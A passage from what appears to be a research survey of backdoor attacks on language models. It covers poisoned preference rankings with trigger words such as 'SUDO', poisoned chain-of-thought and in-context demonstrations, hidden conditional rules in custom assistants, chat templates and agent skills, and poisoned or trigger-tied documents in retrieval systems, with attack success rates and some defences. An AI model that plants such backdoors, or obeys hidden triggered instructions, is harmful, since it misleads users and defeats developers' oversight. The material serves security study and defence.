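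If so, a defender should train on inputs that resemble the triggered ones, but usually doesn't know the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and then training it away. In 115 experiments on agents built from an 8-billion-parameter model, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Training the agent to carry out the user's task normally despite the known trigger then pushed the original backdoor's ASR below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Traces of the original trigger remained visible inside the model, even where it no longer caused the payload.

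The defender might also recover the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the defender can extract some of them from the finished model.

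## Preference data: a trigger word learned from human rankings

Rando and Tramèr (2023) showed in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that an attacker can plant a backdoor through human preference rankings. The backdoored model complies with any harmful request that includes the trigger word "SUDO". Preference data usually gives an attacker less control than instruction data, because a ranking only indicates which of two answers is better, while instruction data can show the model exactly what to say.

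### What the annotator controls

The attacker is one of the annotators helping a developer make a model harmless. Each annotator writes requests meant to provoke harmful answers, gets two answers to each from a model, and marks the less harmful one. The attacker ends some requests with the trigger and marks the more harmful answer instead. The attacker controls the request and the ranking, but the model writes both answers.

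The developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, which scores the language model's new answers during reinforcement learning. The developer reuses the annotators' requests, including those containing the trigger word, but the attacker can no longer rank the answers. The backdoor therefore has to enter the reward model first and then reach the language model through the reward model's scores.

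### One flipped ranking, worked through

Let r(p, x) be the reward model's score for answer x to request p. For each pair of answers, training reduces

Loss = −log σ( r(p, chosen) − r(p, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into the probability that an annotator would choose the first answer.

Suppose the reward model gives a refusal 2 points and a harmful answer 0, with or without the trigger. If an honest annotator chose the refusal, the loss is −log σ(2), or 0.127. If the attacker added the trigger and chose the harmful answer, the loss is −log σ(−2), or 2.127. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 1 − σ(2) = 0.119 for the honest pair and 1 − σ(−2) = 0.881 for the flipped pair, which is more than seven times as large.

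The reward model could respond in several ways. The table gives the loss for each if 5% of the pairs are flipped.

| What the reward model does | Honest pair | Flipped pair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the trigger | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.227 |
| Scores both answers equally | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Reverses the two scores when the trigger is present | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

Reversing the scores satisfies both the attacker and the honest annotators, so training favours the backdoor.

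### From the reward model to the finished model

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attacker using about 42,500 comparisons published by Anthropic. They added the trigger to a random share of the requests and swapped their chosen and rejected answers. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and measured how often each scored the harmless answer higher.

| Poison rate | 7 billion, no trigger | 7 billion, trigger | 13 billion, no trigger | 13 billion, trigger |
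|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned (212), the smaller reward model preferred the harmful answer in 57.5% of triggered pairs, only slightly more often than chance. With 5% poisoned, the reversal was nearly complete. A complete reversal would give an accuracy of about 27%, because the clean model agreed with the annotators 73% of the time.

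The researchers tested the finished language models on 224 requests, with and without the trigger, and used a clean reward model to score one answer to each. They report these scores, not an attack success rate (ASR). At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when the poison rate reached 5%, and it was stronger at 10%. Without the trigger, the answers stayed as harmless as before. A rate of 3% was enough if reinforcement learning made two passes through the data, or if all the poisoned examples concerned one topic, such as murder. The single-topic backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

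The reward model is easier to corrupt than the language model because each flipped pair contains the harmful answer the attacker wants it to prefer. During reinforcement learning, the language model learns only from answers it writes, and if it nearly always refuses, the reward model has few harmful answers to reward. Rando and Tramèr suggest that more poisoned data helps the attack by making the reward model more confident and by putting more triggered requests into reinforcement learning. The accuracy figures also count even the narrowest preference as a win, while reinforcement learning depends on the size of the difference in reward.

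Reinforcement learning also seems to have made the backdoor universal. Supervised fine-tuning alone, with 5% or 10% of the data poisoned, did not produce a backdoor that worked on unseen requests.

### Attackers with other powers

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), *BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describe three related attacks that each assume different access.

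| Attack | What the attacker may alter | Trigger | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Requests and rankings | A word in the request | Harmful answers |
| RankPoison (Wang and colleagues) | Existing rankings only | A question that begins with "How" | Longer answers |
| BadGPT (Shi and colleagues) | The whole reward model and its training | A rare string in the request | A wrong sentiment label |
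| Best-of-Venom (Baumgärtner and colleagues) | Adds new pairs, including written answers | None | Praise or criticism of a chosen subject |

Wang and colleagues object that annotators can usually only rank answers, and that a word like "SUDO" would stand out in the data. Whether annotators also write requests depends on the developer. In the procedure behind Anthropic's dataset, the same person wrote the request and ranked the answers. Giving these jobs to different people would stop a lone attacker of the kind Rando and Tramèr describe, but not RankPoison.

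RankPoison flips the rankings of pairs in which the rejected answer is much longer but a clean reward model gives both answers similar safety scores. With 5% of the rankings flipped, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model gave longer answers than a clean model to 70.15% of "How" questions and 54.37% of other requests, based on one answer per request. The backdoor also affected requests without the trigger, increasing the average answer from 62 to 71 tokens and the share of harmful answers from 8.5% to 14.3%. The attacker needs to see the whole dataset to choose which pairs to flip.

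BadGPT reached a 98.37% attack success rate at a 10% poison rate, though Shi and colleagues do not give the number of attempts per input. The task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews, so the result resembles those of older attacks on text classifiers. The attacker also gives the victim a finished reward model, so a high poison rate has no downside for the attacker.

Best-of-Venom has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor as defined here, but it helps explain how poisoning passes from the reward model to the finished model. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the language model writes 32 answers to each request, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on the chosen answers. After three rounds, the attack had worked for 18 of 24 combinations of subject, sentiment and dataset. In some cases the top-ranked answer mentioned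 the subject as the attacker wanted for at least 95% of requests, but this figure counts only the answers that the poisoned reward model ranked highest.

The attack always worked if the language model already mentioned the subject favourably or unfavourably, as the attacker intended, in more than 5.3% of its answers before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning could then amplify this habit, much of which the attacker had created by also poisoning the earlier supervised training. On the larger dataset, the poison was 1% of the preference pairs but 5.1% of the supervised examples. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore recommend taking preference data and supervised training data from different sources.

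### Poisoning without a reward model

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) attacked DPO by poisoning randomly chosen pairs from the same Anthropic data. They still needed a poison rate of about 4% to 5%, even though DPO has no separate reward model that an attacker must corrupt first.

Selecting which pairs to poison reduced the amount of poison needed. The researchers first trained a clean model, then flipped the pairs in which it most strongly favoured the chosen answer. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the finished models' answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, a Llama 2 7B model trained with 0.5% selected poison scored 3.42, almost the same as one trained with 4% random poison (3.43). After only two passes, the model with selected poison scored 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random poison at the same rate.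 To select pairs this way, an attacker also needs the dataset and access to a suitable model. The best pairs for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for Mistral and Gemma, the other two models tested.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 open models trained with DPO. In one test, the attacker edited 3% of the preferred answers to mention a company or political subject and added a trigger to the requests. Averaged over four subjects, the trigger increased such mentions by 0.7 to 81.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. The choice of trigger could matter even more than the choice of model. On Llama 3 8B, a common conversational question used as the trigger raised mentions of Tesla by 5.6 points, while "SUDO" raised them by 96.6.

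For the conversational trigger on that model, they fitted the curve

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r the poison rate. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a little poison can change a model substantially. Their formula gives a different impression, because f is about 0.1% at a poison rate of 0.5%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. A curve this steep looks much like a threshold.

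*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) found that a preference learned from poisoned rankings carried over only partly to the answers the models wrote. After DPO with 10% poisoned pairs, Pythia-2.8B preferred the attacker's answer in 98.7% of those pairs and Qwen2.5-7B in 99.6%, but the attack success rate on new prompts was lower.

The researchers suggest that this happens because DPO trains the model on how likely one answer is relative to another. If training halves the probability of a harmful answer but cuts that of a refusal to a twentieth, the ratio of harmful answers to refusals rises tenfold. The model's ranking has moved towards the attacker's, but the model is less likely than before to write the harmful answer. The gap between judging and writing therefore remains even without a reward model. Both test models are small and predate 2025, so the result may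 not hold for current systems.

### Is a 5% poison rate impractical?

Rando and Tramèr wrote that needing to poison 5% of the data "might be impractical in real scenarios". For their dataset, 5% is about 2,100 comparisons. InstructGPT had about forty labelers, so two of them would have supplied about 5% of the rankings if the work was shared equally. On a team of that size, the main obstacle to an attack would be a second person checking the rankings.

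Larger preference datasets may be harder to poison, because the share of poisoned examples may matter more than their number, unlike in pretraining. Rando and Tramèr found that two passes over the data at a poison rate of 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, even though the model saw more triggered requests. However, they did not vary the size of the dataset, and repeating poisoned examples may strengthen a backdoor less than adding new ones.

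The poison rate is also no obstacle for someone who handles the whole dataset. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a malicious training platform that finds the pairs on a chosen topic and flips their rankings before training the reward model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) considers attackers who are ordinary users and can only give feedback on a model's answers. After DPO training on 2,000 pairs, 10% of them poisoned, the model gave the attacker's false information in 5% of open-ended answers. This attack was meant to mislead all users, so it also has no trigger, but it shows that attackers can poison preference data without working as annotators.

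Later work also avoids conspicuous trigger words. *GREAT* (2025) uses emotionally worded requests as the trigger and reports that the backdoor responds to triggers that were not in the poisoned data.

Developers who replace human rankings with automatic checks still face backdoor attacks. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a backdoor during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs no reward model. A survey category called "preference data" would leave this attack out, even though it occurs at a neighbouring step of training. The 5% figure is therefore a fair estimate for randomly chosen, flipped rankings in one procedure, but not a good reason to dismiss the whole stage.

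### When is a ranking false?

A poisoned ranking is harder to spot than a false class label, which an inspector can often catch by checking a single input. A ranking compares two answers that may both be bad, and honest annotators often disagree about which is better.

Comparing two answers also changes what the trigger has to do. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) treats a preference as a label, either "first" or "second", and puts the trigger inside one of the answers. The reward model can then favour the marked answer, as a backdoored classifier favours one label. Rando and Tramèr put the trigger in the request, which both answers share, so their reward model has to reverse the judgement it would otherwise make rather than favour a fixed label. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses this reversal as a test. A defender adds a suspected trigger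 to the request, leaves both answers unchanged and checks whether their order reverses.

Clean-label and dirty-label poisoning are therefore harder to tell apart in preference data. Rando and Tramèr's attack is dirty-label, because the annotator was told to choose the less harmful answer and did the opposite. RankPoison also flips rankings, but it prioritizes pairs that differ little in safety, where a flipped ranking could look like ordinary disagreement between annotators. (*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an image attacker with similar limits, who changes the labels but not the images.) When Fu and colleagues add a brand name to the already better answer, the ranking may still be correct, so an inspector who checks only the rankings would have no reason to remove the poisoned answer.

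## Demonstrations in the prompt: backdoors without any training

The attacks described so far change what a model learns in training. An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the demonstrations (solved examples) that come before the question in a prompt. In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this method to attack commercial models without access to their weights or training data.

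### BadChain: a false step in the working

In chain-of-thought prompting, each demonstration shows the working as well as the answer, and the model then writes out its own working for the new question. BadChain poisons some of the demonstrations. The attacker adds a trigger to the question and an extra step to the end of the working, then changes the answer to match. This is a shortened example from the paper:

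| | Ordinary demonstration | Poisoned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A car park holds 3 cars and 2 more arrive. How many cars are there? | The same question, followed by the trigger |
| Working | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5, then 5 × 2.1 = 10.5 |
| Answer | 5 | 10.5 |

Suppose a user then asks how many eggs there are in four boxes of six. The model calculates 4 × 6 = 24 and gives that answer. If the question ends with the trigger, the model also copies the extra step, multiplying 24 by an arbitrary factor of 2.1, and answers 50.4. The trigger was either a few keyboard symbols or a rare phrase, such as "in arcane parlance".

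The attack depends on the extra step. An earlier method that added the trigger and changed the answer, with no step connecting them, never exceeded an attack success rate (ASR) of 18.3% on the same tasks.

Xiang and colleagues tested four models on six tasks: three sets of mathematics problems, two sets of commonsense questions and a puzzle about joining the last letters of words. The payload varied with the task. For example, it reversed the answers to yes-or-no questions. The table gives averages over all six tasks. In half the tests the model answered each question once, and in the other half it answered each question ten times and the most common answer counted.

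| Model | Accuracy without the attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.9% | 76.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 66.4% | 87.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 97.0% |

These rates measure how often the model carried out the false step, even if it made a mistake elsewhere. On the hardest mathematics problems, with one answer per question and a phrase as the trigger, the attack had an ASR of 95.3% against GPT-4, but the model gave the exact number the attacker wanted only 47.7% of the time. The attack usually had little effect on questions without the trigger, but there were exceptions, such as the phrase-trigger attack on Llama 2, which lowered its accuracy on school mathematics questions without the trigger from 49.6% to 30.5%.

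#### Are stronger reasoners easier to attack?

Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with better reasoning are more susceptible. GPT-4 was both the most accurate model and the easiest to attack. It also needed fewer poisoned demonstrations. On school mathematics with the symbol trigger, they poisoned four of the eight demonstrations for GPT-4 and all eight for GPT-3.5. Taking the most common of ten answers, which generally improves accuracy, did not lower the attack success rate in 41 of 48 comparisons.

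The comparison covers only four models, however, and PaLM 2 had a slightly higher ASR than GPT-3.5 despite being less accurate. Good reasoning can also work against the attack. When asked to explain the trigger as well as answer the question, GPT-4 once followed the false step to a result of 126%, judged this impossible and dropped the step.

GPT-4 also learned a fairly narrow pattern from the demonstrations. The trigger came at the end of each poisoned question. Moving it to the middle of the user's question reduced the ASR on school mathematics from 97% to 6%, although position mattered much less for the commonsense and last-letter tasks.

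They also tried to break the link between the step and the answer by shuffling the reasoning within the demonstrations. Shuffling the steps reduced GPT-4's ASR on school mathematics to 37.7% and its accuracy without an attack from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling all the words in the steps almost eliminated the backdoor but reduced accuracy without an attack to 53.5%.

### ICLAttack: correct labels

BadChain's poisoned demonstrations contain wrong answers, which a careful reader could spot. ICLAttack, from *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024), keeps every label correct. It has two versions.

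In the first attack, the attacker adds a fixed sentence to some of the negative film reviews among the demonstrations. The model associates the sentence with the negative label, so it labels a positive review negative if the review contains that sentence. In the second attack, the attacker changes the wording around some of the negative demonstrations, such as the question asking for the sentiment, and puts the same wording around the user's review. The user's own text needs no trigger. The attacker now decides when the backdoor activates, and it affects every review while the altered wording is in place.

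On OPT, a family of open models from Meta, the ASR averaged about 95% across film reviews, offensive posts and news topics. The model picks the most probable label, so each input needs only one attempt. The first version's ASR stayed above 90% with more than four poisoned demonstrations, whereas clean-label poisoning of training data can take hundreds of examples.

Larger models were not easier to attack. For the first version, the ASR on film reviews fell from 96.2% on the 7-billion-parameter Falcon model to 93.5% on the 40-billion model and 86.6% on the 180-billion model. As with BadChain, the trigger's position could matter a great deal. On one OPT model, the ASR was 99.8% with the sentence at the end of each review and 36.2% with it at the beginning.

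### Hidden instructions in customized assistants

An attacker who controls the prompt can also state the rule outright. A customized assistant, such as one of the "GPTs" that OpenAI lets people publish, is a general model with instructions that a third party wrote and that users normally can't see. In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) added a sentence telling the model to give a certain answer if the input had a certain word, sentence structure or topic.

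The experiments covered six models, apparently with one response per input. With a trigger word in film reviews, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 82.3% and 100%. These figures seem to include reviews whose correct label was already the one the attacker wanted, so a clean model would score about 50%. The translation results are more convincing because the attacker's target output was a refusal, which the models never gave without the attack. The ASR for translation was at least 99.5% on all six models.

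More capable models followed the hidden rule more reliably on harder tasks. When the task was to summarise a conversation, the ASR was 27.5% on Mistral-7B and 100% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku. When Zhang and colleagues put the rule in a 1,084-word prompt for classifying film reviews, the ASR fell to 39% on Mistral-7B but stayed at 100% on GPT-4.

Zhang and colleagues also tried poisoning two of four demonstrations without adding a rule, and the ASR was only 39.5% to 53.0%, about chance level. These results don't necessarily contradict the success of ICLAttack, because the setups differed. Zhang and colleagues used a rare word at the beginning of the review as the trigger, and Zhao and colleagues had found that this position worked poorly and that rare words were less effective than whole sentences. The models and the numbers of demonstrations also differed.

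A platform can read the instructions even if users can't. Zhang and colleagues planted a rule in the prompts of 198 real assistants and asked GPT-4 to check each prompt sentence by sentence. It found every planted rule but also flagged 7.7% of the clean prompts. On a platform with three million assistants, that rate would produce about 230,000 false alarms. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a coding assistant and refines its hidden instruction by repeatedly querying the model.

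### When the rule is in the weights

The title of *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, by Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), suggests another attack on demonstrations, but here the user writes an honest prompt and the attacker supplies the model. The backdoor must work whatever demonstrations and wording the user chooses for the target task, while leaving other tasks alone. The attacker therefore fine-tunes the model on a mixture of clean and triggered examples and minimises

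Loss on these examples + λ ‖θ̂ − θ‖

where θ is the original weights, θ̂ the backdoored ones and λ the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

Kandpal and colleagues trained the backdoor with one prompt for judging sentiment and tested it with 12 others. On a 6-billion-parameter model, the ASR exceeded 90% for all 12, but it was less consistent on smaller models. The most accurate prompts also tended to have the highest ASR, so a user who searched for a good prompt would probably strengthen the backdoor without knowing it.

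The defences also differ from those for a poisoned prompt, because changing the weights can be enough here but rewriting the prompt is not. Fine-tuning a 2.7-billion-parameter model on ordinary web text for 500 steps reduced the ASR from 97% to 13%, compared with 6% before the attack. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles reduced it only to 37%. Adding the trigger to correctly labelled demonstrations also weakened the backdoor, especially in smaller models, but a user would have to know the trigger.

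### Rules that travel with a model or a skill

Recent attacks put the rule in files that people download and reuse. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the format a model expects. The template runs every time the model answers. In GGUF, a popular file format for open models, the template comes in the same file as the weights.

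The attacker downloads such a file, alters the template and publishes the result. If T is the original template, m the conversation and π a hidden instruction, the altered template T′ produces

T′(m) = π, then T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The attack leaves the weights unchanged and alters the prompt the model receives only when the trigger is present. The altered files also passed the automatic security scans on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The site held more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. Volunteers make many of them because developers usually release their models in other formats.

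Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models on 500 factual questions. The trigger was a polite request for precision, and the payload was an instruction to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the trigger was combined with the altered template. Either one alone had little effect.

Other researchers have hidden backdoors in agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task calls for them. In *ElasticBack* (2026), the attacker hides a conditional rule in the skill's instruction file, and a harmless-looking phrase in the user's request activates it. *SkillTrojan* (2026) divides the payload among several scripts, so an inspector who reads one file at a time would not find all of it. Each script does its advertised job, but when the trigger is present it also produces an encrypted fragment, and the last script puts the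 fragments together.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

BadChain's results come from models released in 2023, and most of the models ICLAttack targeted are older. The chat-template experiments include more recent models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, so they are better evidence that a conditional instruction in the prompt still works. They are weaker evidence for poisoned demonstrations, which require the model to infer the rule from examples. None of the 18 models is close to the strongest commercial systems of 2026.

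The newer results also don't fully fit the idea that better reasoning makes a model easier to attack. On AgentDojo, which tests agents that use tools, the template backdoor had an ASR of 60.9% on Mistral-8B and 68.9% on GPT-OSS-20B, with one run per combination of user task and attacker's task. The ASR was only 19.2% on Qwen3-8B, which writes out long reasoning before it acts.

Fogel and colleagues call this an artefact of how the model runs, not a safety property. In most of the failed attacks, Qwen3-8B either ran out of tokens while reasoning or focused only on the user's task. Running out of tokens is an accident, but a defender would want the model to focus on the user's task.

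### Backdoor or malicious prompt?

Researchers disagree about whether a rule in a prompt should count as a backdoor. One objection is that the model itself is not compromised, since its weights are clean, it follows its instructions as intended, and the rule disappears with the prompt. Inspecting or retraining the model would therefore be pointless, and calling the attack a backdoor directs attention to the wrong component. Fendley and colleagues leave prompt attacks out of their review. Another objection is that an attacker who can alter every request doesn't need a trigger, because the attacker could ask for the wrong answer directly. This applies to one of BadChain's scenarios, in which the attacker intercepts the user's prompts.

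The argument for calling these attacks backdoors is that people use a whole system, not just its weights. One hidden prompt can affect thousands of users and stay in place for months before the trigger appears, with no further action by the attacker. *ICLShield* (2025) accordingly treats poisoned demonstrations as backdoors even though they change no parameters. An attack on instruction data by Yan and colleagues also supports this view. They trained a model to answer certain requests as if the user had added a hidden instruction, and an altered chat template actually adds one. A tester who saw only the answers might be unable to tell which method the attacker had used, so it would be odd to call only the first a backdoor.

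The second view fits the definition used here, which refers to a system's behaviour rather than its weights. But the definition covers only cases where the rule is already in place when someone else's input activates it. BadChain counts as a backdoor if a company buys a poisoned prompt and reuses it for its customers, but not if the attacker rewrites each request as it arrives.

Prompt injection is a related attack in which untrusted text, such as an email or a web page, gets a model to follow instructions that its user or developer did not give. It needs no trigger and often takes effect as soon as the model reads the text. An attack can be both a prompt injection and a backdoor if the injected text contains a rule that takes effect only when a trigger appears.

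The terms "prompt injection" and "backdoor" can overlap in skill files. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025) calls malicious instructions in a skill prompt injections, while *ElasticBack* distinguishes always-active instructions from a backdoor, which needs a trigger. A conditional rule in a third-party skill file fits both terms, as does a poisoned document in a retrieval store if it affects only questions that contain a trigger.

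## Retrieval: poisoned documents and backdoored retrievers

An attacker's text can also enter a prompt through a document store. An attacker can therefore change the answers of a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system by altering its documents, its retriever or both, without modifying the language model.

### How one document displaces another

Most of these attacks target dense retrievers, which compare questions and documents as lists of numbers, called vectors. One trained encoder, f, handles questions and another, g, handles documents. The retriever ranks each document d for a question q by

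score(q, d) = f(q) · g(d)

The dot means that the retriever multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The system then puts the k highest-scoring documents in the prompt.

Suppose a library's chatbot reads only the top-ranked document. A visitor asks when the library opens on Sunday, and the encoder turns the question into the vector (0.6, 0.8). Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect.

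| Document | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday opening hours | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.80 |
| Weekday opening hours | (1, 0) | 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.60 |
| Planted page with false Sunday hours | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 |

With the planted page in place, the chatbot reads only the false Sunday hours instead of the correct ones. The score measures how close a document is to the question, not whether it is true or who wrote it.

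### PoisonedRAG: documents for a chosen question

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, chose questions and a false answer to each, such as "Tim Cook" for the head of OpenAI. They then added a few short texts per question to the document store. Their attacker cannot read the store or query the language model, and in the "black-box" version does not know the retriever either. Each planted text has to meet two conditions:

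- **Retrieval condition:** the text ranks among the k documents that the system retrieves for the question.
- **Generation condition:** a language model that reads only this text gives the false answer.

These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would rank very high but give the model nothing to answer with. Zou and colleagues therefore joined two pieces of text, S and I. The piece I makes the false claim in about 30 words. GPT-4 wrote it, and the researchers asked for another version if the claim did not produce the false answer. Getting a working version took fewer than three attempts on average. The piece S raises the rank of the combined text. In the black-box version, S is the question itself, Q. An attacker who knows the retriever's parameters can instead search for the S that maximises f(Q) · g(S + I).

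The researchers tested 100 questions from each of three datasets. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw their documents from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO draws them from the web. The document stores held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. The black-box attack planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five texts for each question. On Google's PaLM 2, the attack success rate (ASR) was 97% for Natural Questions, 99% for HotpotQA and 91% for MS-MARCO, apparently with one answer per question. Across eight language models, the ASR ranged from 88% to 99%.

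These figures count an attack as successful if the model's response contains the attacker's answer. One response counted even though the model placed the false claim "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. When the researchers checked GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions by hand, the ASR fell from 97% to 92%.

Five texts among 2.7 million is a poison rate of about 0.0002%, but this figure says little about the attack. The language model reads only the five retrieved texts, and on Natural Questions 96% of those were poisoned. Zou and colleagues also varied the number of planted texts among the five, again with the black-box attack on PaLM 2:

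| Planted texts among the five retrieved | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The highest attack success rates therefore depend on crowding out the true documents. The attack also succeeded less often against an agent that could search several times before answering, with success rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets.

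### Do the early success rates hold up?

An attacker may be able to add only one document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question, and *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks under the same limit. On four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, PoisonedRAG's ASR was only 22% to 46%, which is roughly what the earlier results with one planted text among five would suggest.

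Lu and colleagues' own attack reached 61% to 91%. It plants a document that states that the old answer used to be correct, describes made-up events that changed it, and claims that several authorities now support the new one. This may help when the model also reads a true document, because the planted text explains the contradiction. A high rank was not enough to change an answer. On Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions with PoisonedRAG and only 47% with ToxicRAG, yet ToxicRAG changed many more answers.

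The absolute rates are much less informative, because the document stores were tiny. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed 115 to 127 clean passages and added 100 planted ones, so the attacker supplied nearly half the store. The attacker's share was a third for HotpotQA and about 1% for MS-MARCO. ToxicRAG's ASR fell in the same order, from 86–91% to 74–80% and then 61–63%, although the datasets also differ in other ways. Each figure comes from a single run, and two runs with nominally the same settings gave 88% and 71%. ToxicRAG's lead of at most 11 percentage points over the best earlier attack could therefore easily be noise.

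*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined two other assumptions. Earlier experiments mostly used short texts that entered the store whole, but real systems split long documents into chunks and index each one separately, which can divide the attacker's text between chunks. Earlier attackers also assumed that users would ask the question in exactly the expected words.

To get around both problems, Hu and colleagues trained a small language model to write the planted texts. During training, they split each text at a random point and rewarded the model according to the more effective half. They also rewarded it for texts that worked for several wordings of the question. The target system used chunks of 128 tokens and read the three highest-ranked. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama 3 8B writing the answers, their attack, Confundo, misled the system on 88% of questions,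 compared with 54% for the best earlier attack. When the researchers rephrased the questions, the earlier attacks lost a further 40% to 50%, and Confundo lost 7%.

Document preprocessing weakens the earlier attacks considerably, but the best of them still worked on more than half the questions. It is also not a reliable defence against an attacker who prepares for it. Confundo's attack success rate (ASR) stayed between 86% and 92% when the researchers changed the model that wrote the answers, including when they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rephrasing both the questions and the retrieved text reduced its ASR on Llama 3 8B from 88% to 73%.

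### Backdoor or misinformation?

PoisonedRAG resembles a backdoor, although nobody adds a trigger to the question. The attacker plants poisoned documents, the system answers most other questions normally, and a user later activates the attack by asking the target question. Yan and colleagues used a topic as the trigger in their attack on instruction data, so a whole question could arguably be a trigger too.

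The argument for calling the attack misinformation is that the language model works as intended, answering from the documents it receives. Zou and colleagues call their attack, PoisonedRAG, "knowledge corruption" and distinguish it from data poisoning and backdoor attacks because it does not alter the training data of either the language model or the retriever. *RevPRAG* (2024), a study of detecting such attacks, likewise describes PoisonedRAG as retrieval corruption.

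One of Zou and colleagues' comparisons supports this view. When they planted the false claims without the questions in front, the ASR was still 69% on Natural Questions, 57% on MS-MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA. An honest mistake in an encyclopedia could have the same effect. The planted texts also came up for users who asked something else, as when a question about the number of seasons of a *Star Wars* series retrieved a false text about the number of Death Stars in *Star Wars*.

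PoisonedRAG is better described as targeted misinformation, written to rank high in retrieval, than as a backdoor. Someone who plants a conventional backdoor can pair any trigger with any payload. For example, a sticker can make a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In PoisonedRAG, the payload has to be an answer to the question. If the question alone counted as a trigger, every false sentence in a document store would be a backdoor for the questions it answers. A defender also gains nothing by searching for a hidden trigger, but may catch the false claim by checking it against other sources.

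### Documents that wait for a trigger

In Phantom and BadRAG, two attacks from 2024, the attacker adjusts the wording of a planted document until it scores high for questions that contain the trigger, whatever their other words are, and low for questions that don't. Phantom uses a word or short phrase as the trigger, while BadRAG can use a group of words about one subject. Once the system retrieves the document, its text pushes the language model towards the payload, such as a refusal or a biased answer.

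In the library example, suppose each vector has a third number that responds to one rare word. This number is 0 for the genuine documents and for the visitor's original question. Adding the word changes the question's vector from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0.6, 0.8, 1). The attacker plants a document, which does not have to mention opening hours. Its vector is (0, 0, 1), so it scores 0 for the original question and 1 for the triggered one. The page with the Sunday hours scores 0.80 both times, so the planted document displaces it only when the trigger is present.

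Tying a poisoned document to a trigger fits the definition of a backdoor, with the backdoor kept in the document store. This can also take the attacker less work than PoisonedRAG, which needs new texts for each target question, because a document tied to a trigger can affect many questions the attacker never anticipated. AgentPoison applies a similar idea to an agent's store of past experience.

Both attacks require the attacker to know how the retriever will embed the document and the triggered questions. They assume access to the retriever's parameters, which is realistic if the victim uses a public model. A different retriever may embed the same texts differently, so that the triggered questions no longer retrieve the document.

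Success also depends on two events. If the payload never appears without the planted document, then

ASR = Pr[ document retrieved, given the trigger ] × Pr[ payload, given the trigger and the document ]

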